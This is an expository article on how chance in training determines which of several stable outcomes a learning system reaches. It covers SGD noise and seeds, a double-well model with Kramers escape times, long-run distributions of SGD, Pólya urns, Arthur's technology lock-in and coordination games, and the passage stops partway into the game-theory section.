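# Path dependence and random selection among stable outcomes in learning systems

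## What it means for a learning system to have several stable outcomes

Many learning systems can settle into more than one final state. A neural network can learn one of several rules for the same task, and two players who learn from repeated play can settle on one of several conventions. Chance events during learning help determine which state a particular run reaches. Economists, mathematicians and machine-learning researchers have each studied this effect, under names such as path dependence, equilibrium selection and training instability.

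*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which two copies of a neural network for classifying images are trained separately. Both copies start with the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and use the same code and training images. The runs differ only in the order of the images and in the small random changes that the program makes to them, such as flipping a picture left to right. The two finished networks still have different weights. It is harder to tell whether they also differ in a way that a user would notice.

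### Weights, loss and basins

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its parameters, or weights, and training consists of changing them. A loss function measures how badly the network does on a set of examples: the lower the loss, the better the fit. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the program draws a small random batch of examples, works out which change in the weights would reduce the loss on that batch fastest, and takes a small step that way:

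w_new = w_old − η · g(w_old, B)

Here w is the list of weights, B is the batch, g is the gradient (the direction in which the loss on B rises fastest) and η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. A batch is only a sample of the data, so each step differs slightly in direction from the one the full data set would give. SGD noise is the randomness that batch order and data augmentation (the random alteration of examples) add to the steps.

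Now suppose there is no noise, so every step follows the loss on all the data. The loss then works like height in a landscape, and each starting point has exactly one downhill route. A locally stable outcome is a state the system returns to after a small disturbance, like the bottom of a valley. Its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which noise-free learning leads to it. A basin boundary is the set of states that separates two basins, like a ridge between two valleys.

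The picture fits large networks only loosely. Their valleys tend to be flat in many directions, so a disturbed network may return to the valley but not to the exact point it left. It often makes more sense to treat the whole valley, or the behaviour that goes with it, as the outcome.

Nobody can map the basins of a network with millions of weights, so researchers use a stand-in. They average the weights of two trained networks in every proportion, which traces a straight line between the networks in weight space, and measure the error along that line. Frankle and colleagues define the error barrier as the highest error on the line minus the mean error of its two end points. If the barrier is about zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity, meaning they can be averaged in any proportion without a rise in error. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) uses "loss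 basin" for a region of low loss connected in this straight-line sense.

A loss basin of this kind describes the loss landscape between two trained networks, while a basin of attraction describes where training leads from a given start, though the two often coincide. In general, a barrier is the rise in loss or error that a system must cross to get from one solution to another. The barrier along a straight line is only an upper limit on that rise, because a curved path may have a lower one. Frankle and colleagues expect curved paths of constant error to join all the networks they examine, including pairs with a high barrier on the straight line between them.

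### Where the chance comes from

Computers draw "random" numbers from a generator, a program that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. Changing the seed may change the starting weights, the data order or both, depending on the code. Summers and Dinneen (2021) list the main sources of chance in ordinary training in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*. The table follows their list and adds exploration, which belongs to reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards it receives for its actions.

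| Source of chance | What varies between runs | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | The values in the network before the first step | The seed in force when the program creates the network |
| Batch order | Which examples share a batch, and when each batch comes | The seed of the shuffling routine |
| Data augmentation | Random crops, flips and similar changes | The seeds of the processes that load the data |
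| Dropout | Which units the program switches off at a given step, a common guard against overfitting | The seed of the training library's generator |
| Exploration | Which actions the learner tries | The seeds of the action sampler and of the simulated environment |
| Order of hardware arithmetic | The rounding of long sums | No seed, only a switch to deterministic operations |

Exploration differs from the other sources of randomness because it changes the data. Shuffling changes the order of a fixed set of examples, but a full pass still includes all of them. A learner that happens to try the left-hand door first learns what is behind it, and its next choices depend on what it found.

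Some training methods add randomness of their own. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026), a study of image generators, counts the fresh noise that the loss function injects at every step as a further source. It also separates randomness in training from randomness in use, since the finished generator starts each picture from a new random draw. A language model that samples its answers can likewise give two different replies to the same question, so different replies from two models are not evidence that the models differ.

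It is easy to misjudge what a seed setting fixes in practice. In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, one command seeds the library's own generator on all devices, but Python and the numerical library NumPy have separate generators with separate seeds. A contributor to the forum thread *Dataloaders multiprocess with torch.manual_seed* explains that the main process shuffles the data, while worker processes, each with its own seed, augment it. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a training tool for language models, has a `seed` setting and a separate `data_seed` setting for the data order. If the user leaves `data_seed` empty, it takes the value of `seed`, so changing `seed` changes both.

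The timing of the seed also matters. In the forum thread *Fixing the random seed in the Trainer*, a user had fixed the seed but still got slightly different results on each run. The program had drawn the random weights of the model's final part before the tool set the seed, so the runs started from different weights. In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, the seed controlled the starting weights and dropout but not the shuffling, and all three runs in each group went through the data in the same order. The paper discloses this, but a reader who saw only "three seeds" would have assumed that the order varied.

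Random seeds do not control the variation that comes from hardware arithmetic. Parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding changes with the order. Summers and Dinneen could only switch this variation on or off in the library they tested, and the library ran slower with it off. Even with it off, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software releases or types of machine, according to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018).

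### Four senses of "different"

"The two runs ended differently" can mean that their weights differ, that their weights lie in different basins, that the resulting systems behave differently on ordinary tests, or that they behave differently on unusual inputs. People often confuse these claims, and evidence for one is frequently poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim about how two networks differ is that their weights differ. Reordering the units inside a layer, together with their connections, changes a network's list of weights but leaves its outputs exactly the same, so the distance between two lists of weights means little by itself.

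Researchers usually support the claim that two networks are in different basins by showing a loss barrier on the straight line between their weights. A high barrier means that averaging the two networks will produce a poor one, but it does not establish that they behave differently. A network and a copy with its units reordered will generally have a barrier between them, even though they agree on every input. Kwok and colleagues therefore search for a reordering that lines the units up, then measure the barrier again. If the barrier drops, the difference was largely in how the units were ordered. If it stays, the networks may have learned different functions, or the search may have missed the right reordering. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) similarly warns against reading separation in weights as separation in function.

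An ordinary test uses inputs held back from the same source as the training data. Two classifiers can get the same score on such a test and still give different answers. If each gets 90% of the examples right and their mistakes never overlap, they disagree on 20% of them. A difference in scores, in turn, doesn't always mean that one network is better. Because a test set is a finite sample, a run with a lucky seed can beat another on those particular examples and have no advantage on fresh examples from the same source. Jordan (2023) makes this precise in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*.

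The standard tool for unusual inputs is an out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, build a clean example from strings of brackets. A model must label each string true or false, and two rules fit all of its training data. Under the first rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing brackets. The second also requires proper nesting, which means that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones at any point when the string is read from left to right. Every training string satisfies both rules or neither, so a model can follow either one and make no mistakes on an ordinary test. The rules disagree only on strings such as ")(", which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but is not properly nested.

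Results on a test of this kind may be bimodal, meaning that they form two separate clusters. This pattern suggests two distinct outcomes, whereas a single broad hump suggests variation around one. I would not call two clusters proof, because all-or-nothing scoring can split a smooth range of ability into apparent passes and failures.

If two copies of a network run under the same deterministic program and give different outputs for the same input, their weights must differ. This is the only secure inference between the four claims. Different weights don't imply different outputs, because reordering a network's hidden units can change its weights without changing its outputs. Networks in the same loss basin, with no barrier between them, can still disagree on individual examples.

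### The start and the noise that follows

*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) traces the concept to the historical claim that a slight advantage at the start, or a few chance shocks later on, can change how events turn out. For a learning system, path dependence means that the final outcome depends on chance events or on the order of events along the way. Equilibrium selection, a term from game theory, is the process that determines which of several stable outcomes the system reaches. The terms overlap but are not synonyms. In a noise-free system with two basins of attraction, for example, the starting point alone determines the outcome, and the path from there is not random.

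The essay *Modeling, Measuring, and Distinguishing Path Dependence, Outcome Dependence, and Outcome Independence* calls a process "path dependent" only if early conditions continue to matter, and "outcome dependent" if recent history matters. Training can be either. If noise never stops and is strong enough to carry the system over every barrier, the share of time the system spends in each state may eventually stop depending on where it started. But most training ends well before then, so a finished network can still depend on its first few steps.

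Page's origin story contains two kinds of chance, the initial advantage and the later shocks, and an experiment has to separate them. The final state of a run can be written as F(w₀, ξ), where w₀ is the starting weights and ξ is all the later randomness, such as batch order, augmentation and dropout. If half of all runs end in outcome A and half in outcome B, the starting weights may determine the outcome, with half of the possible starts always leading to A and the other half always leading to B. Alternatively, every start may lead to A with probability one half, with the later randomness determining the outcome. A researcher who gives each run a new start and new noise will find the same even split in both cases. More runs would make the estimate of the split more precise but would not distinguish between the two explanations.

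The remedy is to hold one source fixed while varying the other. Summers and Dinneen give each source its own seed and train many times, changing one seed and keeping the rest fixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses a "train seed" for the starting weights and a "data seed" for the shuffled order, and compares runs that vary only the first, only the second, or both. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) likewise uses sets of models in which only the starting weights or only the data order changes.

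If an experiment uses only one starting point, later noise will look irrelevant when that point is deep inside a basin and decisive when it is close to a boundary. A grid that crosses several starts with several noise draws is more informative, because it can show whether the effect of one depends on the other. Li and colleagues train fifteen models per configuration, combining five seeds for the weights with three for the data order.

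*Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* reports a partial seed study, with the batch order fixed, and treats the measured spread as a lower bound on the full spread. This is correct on average over batch orders, but it may not hold for the one order used, which could be unusually sensitive.

### How identical runs come apart

Two runs that start out identical can diverge in three ways, and the simplest is a small push near a basin boundary. If both copies start close to the boundary, different early batches can push them to opposite sides, and descending the loss then carries them further apart. The noise can be slight because it only has to determine which side each copy ends up on. A push of that size would not change the outcome for copies that start far from the boundary.

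In the second route, training amplifies a tiny difference in the weights. Each step depends on the current weights, so a small discrepancy changes the next step, which enlarges the discrepancy. This needs no continuing noise. Kwok and colleagues isolate the effect by making two copies of a network, disturbing the weights of one, and training both with the same batches, augmentations and other random draws. Any later separation must therefore come from the disturbance and how training changes it. They vary the size and timing of the disturbance to find how large it must be, at each stage of training, for the copies to diverge permanently.

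I doubt that the line between these two routes is sharp. If two nearby starts lead to different outcomes under the same noise-free process, a boundary must run somewhere between them, and the routes differ in how much of the space is close to a boundary. Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983), working on dynamical systems in general, showed that systems with several attractors (roughly, the states toward which a system evolves) commonly require very accurate starting conditions before anyone can predict where they will end up, and they linked this to the fractal dimension of the basin boundaries. With a smooth boundary, halving the error in the starting state roughly halves the share of starts whose outcome is uncertain. With a fractal boundary, which is folded at ever finer scales, halving the error reduces that share by less. The simplest case of the first route has a single smooth boundary,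 but if the boundary is so folded that it passes near almost every start, the first route looks like the second to an observer.

A run can also cross a barrier late, after settling in one basin and perhaps staying there for most of training. Noise keeps pushing it around, and eventually enough pushes in the same direction carry it into another basin. The state it left was metastable, meaning that it lasted a long time but not permanently. Two copies can spend thousands of steps in the same basin and still end in different ones because only one crossed before training stopped. The probability of crossing depends on the height of the barrier, the strength of the noise and the time available, and one can calculate it in simple models. Many recipes lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes a late escape less likely because the size of each step, and so the strength of the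 pushes, scales with the learning rate.

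## A model with one parameter and two minima

The simplest learning system with two stable outcomes has a single weight w and the loss

L(w) = (w² − 1)² / 4

The loss is zero at w = −1 and w = +1, and rises to 1/4 between them at w = 0. Its graph looks like a rounded W, so it is usually called a double well. Because the system has only one parameter, short calculations are enough to analyze both which basin it enters early on and any late escape from it.

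### The landscape without noise

The slope of the loss is w³ − w. If the steps are small, noise-free training follows the equation dw/dt = w − w³, where one unit of time equals 1/η steps, or 100 steps at a learning rate of η = 0.01. Runs that start above 0 go to +1 and runs that start below 0 go to −1, so 0 is the basin boundary. A run that starts exactly at 0 stays there, but even the slightest push sends it toward one of the minima. The barrier between the minima is 1/4. With only one weight, every path between them passes through 0, so the barrier along the straight line is also the lowest crossing.

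The curvature of the loss (its second derivative) is 3w² − 1, which equals 2 at each minimum and −1 at the boundary. Near the boundary, a run's distance from 0 therefore grows like e^t, doubling about every 70 steps. A run that starts at 0.1 takes roughly 300 steps to reach 0.9.

### The temperature of SGD

Noise enters the model when each training example i has its own loss, L(w) + a_i·w, where the numbers a_i average zero and have variance s². The average loss is still L(w), but the slope on example i has an error of a_i. A random batch of B examples averages B of these errors, so the error in its slope has variance s²/B. SGD multiplies the slope by η, so the random part of one step has variance η²s²/B.

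Physicists describe a particle that heat jostles in a landscape with the Langevin equation:

dw = −L′(w) dt + √(2T) dW

Here L′ is the slope, T is the temperature and dW is a random jolt with mean zero and variance dt. One SGD step takes a time η, during which the random part of the Langevin equation has variance 2Tη. Setting the two variances equal gives

T = η s² / (2B)

A higher learning rate acts like a higher temperature, and a larger batch acts like a lower one. *A Diffusion Theory for Deep Learning Dynamics* (Xie, Sato and Sugiyama, 2020) uses the same correspondence for networks with many weights.

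At η = 0.01, a temperature of 0.01 requires s²/B = 2. The typical error in a batch's slope is then about 1.4, while the true slope between the two minima never exceeds 0.39, so noise dominates each step. Over hundreds of steps, the true slope still outweighs the noise because its effects add up while the errors largely cancel.

### Choosing a side early

Close to the boundary the term w³ is negligible, so the Langevin equation becomes dw = w dt + √(2T) dW. For a run that starts at w₀, its solution is

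w(t) = e^t · [ w₀ + √(2T) ∫₀ᵗ e^(−u) dW(u) ]

The factor e^t only magnifies whatever stands in the brackets, so the sign of the bracket decides the outcome. The integral adds up independent normal jolts with ever smaller weights. Its variance is (1 − e^(−2t))/2, which approaches 1/2. The bracket therefore settles to a normal random number with mean w₀ and variance T, and

chance of ending at +1 ≈ Φ(w₀/√T)

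where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, the probability that a standard normal number falls below a given value. For w₀ = 0.1 and T = 0.01 this is Φ(1), or 84%. The other 16% of runs end at −1, although they share the start, the data and the program. Two copies from this start disagree about 27% of the time. The neglected w³ term changes the 84% by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

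Because the weights in the integral shrink over time, early noise affects the outcome more than late noise. About 86% of the variance that decides the outcome comes from the first 100 steps, and a jolt at step 300 has a twentieth of the effect of the same jolt at the start. By then the run has moved too far toward one minimum for a jolt of that size to change the outcome.

The zone of real uncertainty around the boundary is about √T wide. At the same temperature, about one in 740 runs that start at 0.3 ends on the wrong side. Quadrupling the batch size halves the zone's width.

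The formula can also be used to quantify the effect of the starting point separately from that of later noise. Suppose T = 0.01 and each run draws w₀ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the runs end at each minimum, but two runs with the same start and different batches end at different minima only 4.5% of the time. If every run had started at 0, such pairs would end at different minima half the time.

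### Crossing late

A run that has settled at −1 can still escape over the barrier. Hendrik Kramers published the standard formula for the mean waiting time in 1940, in work on chemical reactions. The derivation in Xie and colleagues' appendix compares two quantities. One is the probability of being inside the well, where the weight has had time to settle into a narrow bell-shaped distribution whose width depends on the curvature at the bottom. The other is the flow of probability over the top, which carries a factor exp(−ΔL/T), where ΔL is the barrier, and also depends on how sharply the top curves. Dividing the first by the second gives the mean time to cross:

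τ = 2π / √( L″(minimum) · |L″(top)| ) · exp(ΔL/T)

The double well has curvatures of 2 and −1 and a barrier of 1/4, so τ ≈ 4.44 · exp(0.25/T). The next table gives τ in steps at η = 0.01. Its last column gives the share of runs starting at −1 that are on the far side of the barrier after 100,000 steps, allowing for those that cross and come back.

| Temperature T | Mean time to cross | Mean steps to cross | On the far side after 100,000 steps |
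|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 660 | 66,000 | 48% |
| 0.03 | 18,000 | 1.8 million | 5% |
| 0.02 | 1.2 million | 120 million | 0.08% |
| 0.01 | 320 billion | 32 trillion | practically none |

Lowering the temperature from 0.05 to 0.02 multiplies the wait by about 1,800. After 100,000 steps at T = 0.05, a run's final basin hardly depends on where it started, while at T = 0.02 the starting basin predicts the final one almost perfectly. At T = 0.01, the temperature in the earlier example, a run in practice stays in the basin it settles into during its first few hundred steps.

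Kramers' formula applies when the barrier is several times the temperature. At T = 0.05 the barrier is only five times T, and including the next term in the expansion would lengthen the predicted wait by about 7%.

The formula gives the mean crossing time, but individual runs vary widely around it. *Free energy Wasserstein gradient flow and their particle counterparts* (2025), a mathematical study of such transitions, finds that the crossing time divided by its mean approaches an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, a settled run has the same chance of crossing in the next thousand steps however long it has already waited.

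### How a falling learning rate freezes the choice

The temperature is proportional to the learning rate, so a training schedule that lowers η also lowers the temperature. If s²/B = 10, then η = 0.01 gives T = 0.05 and a mean wait of 66,000 steps. Halving η lowers T to 0.025 and raises the wait to about 20 million steps. The shorter steps account for a factor of 2 in this increase, and the exponential accounts for the rest.

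Now suppose η falls linearly from 0.01 to zero over 100,000 steps. Summing the crossing rate over these steps gives an expected 0.2 crossings per run, compared with 1.5 when η is held constant. About 91% of the expected crossings fall in the first quarter of training and 99.9% in the first half. In the second half, the run still moves towards the bottom of its well and its loss still improves, but it almost never switches wells.

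The order of hot and cold phases therefore affects which minimum a run ends in. A run that starts cold near the boundary settles on one side but can still cross to the other if it heats up later, while a run that starts hot and then cools stays on whichever side it occupied when crossings stopped.

### When the noise depends on the position

So far the noise has had the same strength everywhere, and a small change to the example shows how much the results depend on this. Let the model's output be w², let example i have the target 1 + e_i, where the numbers e_i average zero, and let the loss be a quarter of the squared error. The average loss is again (w² − 1)²/4, plus a constant, so the minima, the boundary and the barrier are unchanged. But the slope of the loss on example i is now w(w² − 1 − e_i), so the noise is proportional to w and vanishes at the boundary, w = 0.

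Each step now multiplies w by 1 − η(w² − 1 − ē), where ē is the batch average of the e_i. At η = 0.01 this factor stays positive unless the expression in brackets exceeds 100, which no reasonable data set would produce. The weight therefore never changes sign, and every run ends on the side where it started, however long it trains. Kramers' formula, with the noise strength measured at the minimum, would instead predict a crossing after a finite wait. The outcomes a run can reach therefore depend on more than the loss landscape.

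In a real network, the noise also depends on direction. It is strong along some combinations of weights and almost absent along others. Theorists have replaced the uniform noise with several more realistic forms, and their conclusions depend on which form they use.

Xie and colleagues assume that near a minimum the covariance of the gradient noise (its strength in every direction) is roughly the matrix of curvatures divided by the batch size. They checked this on a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found correlations of up to 0.999 when the network was already trained. They also assume that the loss is close to quadratic around the minimum and the saddle (the lowest point of the ridge), that the noise is weak, and that the run has settled in its valley before it leaves. Under these assumptions the mean escape time is

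τ = (2π/|H_s|) · exp[ (2B·ΔL/η) · ( q/H_m + (1 − q)/|H_s| ) ]

H_m and H_s are the curvatures at the minimum and at the saddle along the escape route, and q is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the route. The curvature of the minimum now appears inside the exponential. The noise is stronger at a sharp minimum, so the run escapes sooner.

For example, with a barrier of 1/4, a saddle curvature of −1, B = 8, η = 0.1 and q = 1/2, raising the curvature of the minimum from 2 to 4 shortens the stay by a factor of about 148. With uniform noise, the same change would shorten it by a factor of 1.4. This difference is the basis for the claim that SGD favors flat minima exponentially, while uniform noise favors them only mildly.

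Xie and colleagues tested the formula by simulating 100 escapes for each setting, on a ten-parameter test function and on small networks with layers ten units wide. The logarithm of the escape rate changed with batch size, learning rate and sharpness as the formula predicts. This is good evidence for networks of that size, but the assumption that noise follows curvature is less secure away from the minimum. If it held everywhere, the noise would vanish wherever the curvature passes through zero, which in the double well happens at w = ±0.58, between each minimum and the top of the hump. The formula avoids this problem by using only the curvatures at the minimum and the top of the hump.

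Another objection concerns minima that fit the data perfectly. If every example has zero error, every example also has zero slope, so no batch can push the network anywhere. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, point out that the exponential formulas nevertheless predict escape from such a minimum. For a squared-error loss, they derive noise that is proportional to the loss itself as well as to the curvature. By rescaling time so that it runs faster where the loss is high, they turn this into uniform-strength noise on a new landscape, the logarithm of the loss. The escape rate is then proportional to

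[ L(saddle) / L(minimum) ]^−( B/(η·H_m) + 1 − n/2 )

where n counts the directions in which the minimum curves appreciably. What matters is the ratio of the two losses, whereas in Kramers' formula it is their difference. Compare a minimum at loss 0.25 under a saddle at 0.50 with a minimum at 0.01 under a saddle at 0.26. Both barriers are 0.25 high. If the exponent is 10, the factor by which the barrier slows escape is about a thousand in the first case and about 10^14 in the second. As the loss at the minimum goes to zero, escape stops altogether.

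The squared-error double well violates an assumption behind the formula. Mori and colleagues assume that the sensitivity of the output to the weights stays about the same throughout a valley, but in this example it is 2w, which falls to zero at the boundary. Their experiments with a fully connected and a convolutional network support the claim that noise is proportional to loss late in training. Their test of the escape law itself is weaker. They measured how long a network with ten hidden units took to exceed a chosen loss, because they could not tell when it had crossed a real barrier, and n = 9 was the value that made theory and measurement agree.

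The learning rate η is in the exponent of the power law, so for a fixed ratio of losses the waiting time still grows exponentially as η shrinks. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes the result as a power-law dependence on the learning rate, which can be misleading. Kramers' formula and the versions of Xie and Mori all make the logarithm of the waiting time linear in B/η, so an experiment that confirms this linear relationship cannot distinguish between them.

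### Where SGD would spend its time in the long run

Escape times describe one valley at a time. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024), in *What Is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?*, study how a run that never stops divides its time among the valleys. They keep the learning rate constant and analyze SGD's discrete steps directly, because the Langevin approximation's error can build up over very long runs. They use large-deviation theory, the mathematics of very unlikely events, to score each path by how improbable the noise needed to drive SGD along it would be. Downhill paths score zero, and uphill paths score higher the steeper the climb and the weaker the noise.

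The action of a path measures how unlikely noise is to push training along it. Each valley has an energy E, the smallest total action of a set of moves that leads into it from everywhere else, where each move between two valleys follows the path with the least action. For a small learning rate η, the share of time training spends near a valley is roughly proportional to exp(−E/η). Training spends exponentially less time near saddles and hilltops than near at least one minimum.

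If the noise is normal with the same variance σ² everywhere, the energy is 2L/σ². With σ² = s²/B, the share of time the parameter spends at each value is proportional to exp(−L/T), which is the Boltzmann distribution. This share is largest at the deepest minimum. In the double well, the two minima are equally deep, so the parameter divides its time evenly between them.

With uneven noise, the run may spend most of its time in a minimum that is not the lowest. Suppose the double well is tilted so that the climb out is 0.30 on the left and 0.25 on the right, and the variance of the batch slope is 2 on the left and 1 on the right. The left minimum is deeper, but in one dimension the effective barrier to leaving is twice the climb divided by the variance, which is 0.30 on the left and 0.50 on the right. At η = 0.05, the run therefore spends about e⁴, or 55, times as long in the shallower valley.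 Azizian and colleagues prove a more general version for noise that grows with the loss and follows the curvature, in which flatness can outweigh depth. Game theorists use the same kind of calculation to predict which convention a population of error-prone players will follow in the long run.

These theorems cover a very broad class of losses, but they apply only if the noise acts in every direction at every point. The squared-error double well violates this condition at w = 0. Strictly speaking, any network with more weights than training examples also violates it if batch sampling is the only source of noise, because the gradients of N examples can span at most N directions.

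The theorems also leave open how many steps it takes to reach the long-run behavior they describe. In a sequel, *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025) show that the mean number of steps to reach a global minimum is about exp(E/η), with upper and lower bounds that match to leading order. E depends on the starting point and is dominated by the worst trap a run might fall into, even if most runs avoid that trap.

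Their illustration has two parameters and three valleys in a row. Runs start in the middle valley, and the global minimum lies on one side. Some runs go straight there, while others first fall into the valley on the opposite side, which is deeper than the middle one, and must climb out. In 500 runs at each learning rate η, the logarithm of the mean time to reach the global minimum rose almost linearly with 1/η, as the theory predicts. The times formed two clusters that roughly matched the direct and indirect routes.

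When every local minimum is also a global one, E is zero and convergence no longer takes exponentially long. Earlier theorems prove that some very wide networks have only global minima. The same is true of the double well, since both of its minima have zero loss, but moving from one to the other still takes 120 million steps at T = 0.02. A guarantee that training soon reaches the lowest loss therefore does not determine which minimum it reaches.

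### Does training last long enough?

The long-run theorems hold for sufficiently small learning rates, but the time a run needs to reach the long-run distribution grows exponentially as the learning rate falls. The theorems are therefore most accurate at the learning rates where training is least likely to reach that distribution. Practical schedules make reaching it even less likely because they lower the rate during training. According to the 2024 paper, when the learning rate shrinks to zero in the classical way, the limiting distribution depends on where the run starts.

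Measurements on a small network also suggest that the search ends early. In *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network on MNIST with SGD and branched off copies at many points during training. Each copy continued without noise, on the full data set, and so settled at the minimum of whichever valley it was in. They then compared which test images the finished copies got wrong. This avoids a problem with comparing weights, which can differ just because the same units are in a different order. Copies branched off early often made different mistakes, but those branched off after a certain time, the freezing time, all made much the same ones.

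For each of many combinations of learning rate and batch size, the team then trained the network 20 times from the same starting weights, changing only the batches. The network usually froze by the time it first classified every training image correctly. Stronger noise delayed freezing, measured in steps scaled by the learning rate, and led to flatter final valleys. The final weights fell into separate clusters with loss barriers between them, though the runs differed little in test accuracy. Other researchers have measured the same loss of sensitivity by disturbing copies of larger image classifiers.

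Freezing happened here without any cut in the learning rate. Yang and colleagues explain this with a two-valley model in which the barrier grows and both valleys flatten during training. Flatter valleys produce less noise, so the system cools as it trains. Crossings are frequent enough for the long-run formula to hold at each moment until freezing, after which the split between the valleys stays fixed.

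At a fixed stage of training, stronger noise weakens the preference for the flat valley. If that valley is twice as flat as the sharp one, and the barrier is four times the temperature in the sharp valley and eight times the temperature in the flat one, the model puts about 99% of runs in the flat valley. Doubling the noise lowers this to 91%. But stronger noise also delays freezing until a stage when the preference is greater. In the model, this second effect is larger, so stronger noise leaves more runs in the flat valley.

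Late escapes occur in some settings. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) applies Kramers' formula to grokking, a sudden improvement on test data long after the training error has levelled off. In one of its experiments, a model stayed in a less accurate state for about 1,500 passes through the data, then left it, and the test error dropped sharply. Xie and colleagues observed escapes after 50 to 100,000 steps in their small networks, at noise levels that made escape measurable. They suspect that runs with very large batches, which have much less noise, end too soon to explore many minima.

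A rigorous forecast for a particular network is not yet possible. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026), which extends the classical theory to minima with vanishing curvature, notes that applying its formula to SGD would require controlling both the position-dependent noise and the error of the Langevin approximation throughout a crossing. For ordinary training with a falling learning rate, the evidence favours a short period in which the network can still move between basins, followed by a long period in which it settles into one. The long-run formulas may describe the first period reasonably well, but the final basin depends on when that period ends.

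## Learners in urns and coordination games

The noise in the double well stays equally strong unless the learning rate or batch size changes. For many simple learners, the noise fades on its own because each new experience counts for less as experiences accumulate. Mathematicians model such learners with urns of coloured balls. Economists have studied populations in which the noise persists because members never stop making mistakes, and have reached different conclusions about how long early chance events affect the outcome.

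### A learner that repeats what paid off

Suppose a learner has two actions, red and black, which give the same reward. Its memory is an urn that starts with one red and one black ball. In each round, the learner draws a ball at random, takes the action of that colour, puts the ball back and adds another of the same colour. This model is called the Pólya urn.

The sequence red, red, black has probability 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/4 = 1/12, and red, black, red has the same probability, 1/2 · 1/3 · 2/4. Any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, whatever their order. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of k reds is 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n. As n grows, the share of red balls in each run converges to a limit, and across runs that limit is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

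Early draws have most of the influence. The first draw moves the share of red from 1/2 to 2/3 or 1/3, while the thousandth moves it by less than 0.1 percentage points. The first n draws account for n/(n + 2) of the variance in the final share, which is a third after one draw and five sixths after ten.

This urn is path dependent, but it has no basins. The expected share after the next draw always equals the present share, so nothing would pull a run back if someone slipped in a few extra black balls. Basins appear when the feedback is stronger. If the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to its squared share, then at a red share of x the chance of red is

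p(x) = x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

When 60% of the balls are red, for instance, the next ball is red with probability 69%. The difference p(x) − x is negative below 1/2 and positive above it, so shares of 0 and 1 are locally stable, and 1/2 separates their basins of attraction. One colour takes over in every run, and by symmetry each does so with probability 1/2.

The colour drawn first wins 88% of the time. After a red first draw, the chances of further reds are 4/5, 9/10, 16/17 and so on. Their product is 0.54, so the other colour is never drawn in 54% of runs. In the Pólya urn, the first colour ends with a majority in 75% of runs, and the losing colour always keeps some share.

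### Arthur's lock-in

The economist W. Brian Arthur used the same kind of feedback to explain how one technology can drive out another. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), adopters arrive in random order and choose between two technologies. Half of them naturally prefer one and half the other, but each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns.

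While the technologies have similar numbers of users, each adopter follows personal taste, and the lead wanders like a running count of heads minus tails. Once the lead is large enough, the benefit of joining the larger group outweighs taste. From then on everybody chooses the leader, including people who would have preferred its rival. If a lead of ten is enough, it takes 100 adopters on average to reach it. Knowing everyone's tastes would not be enough to predict the winner, because the order of arrival decides it. The winner may be the technology that would have served people less well in the long run.

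Arthur also worked with the mathematicians Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski on urns with a general feedback rule p(x), the probability that the next ball added is of a given colour when that colour's share is x. Under mild conditions, the share settles at a point where p(x) = x and to which it returns after small deviations. The outcome of increasing returns therefore depends on the shape of the feedback. In the Pólya urn, a colour also becomes more likely to be added as its share grows, but this feedback is too weak for one colour to take over.

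In the position paper *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) apply the lock-in argument to societies that deploy AI systems. They suggest that the timing, scale and interface design of a deployment may influence which of several stable arrangements people and machines settle into, and that a bad arrangement may be difficult or impossible to leave. They present this as a risk but do not measure it.

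### Mistakes that never stop

In the following game, two players each choose A or B. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Other player chooses A | Other player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 |

Both all-A and all-B are stable conventions, since nobody gains by being the only one to switch. Everyone earns more under all-A, but B is safer. Against an opponent equally likely to choose either action, a player earns 2 on average from A and 3 from B. Game theorists therefore call B risk-dominant.

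In a population of 21 players, each player chooses, in every round, the best reply to the mix of actions in the previous round. A is the better reply only if more than three quarters of the population chose it, which means at least 16 players. Without mistakes, the population moves to all-A if it starts with at least 16 A-players and to all-B otherwise, and then stays there.

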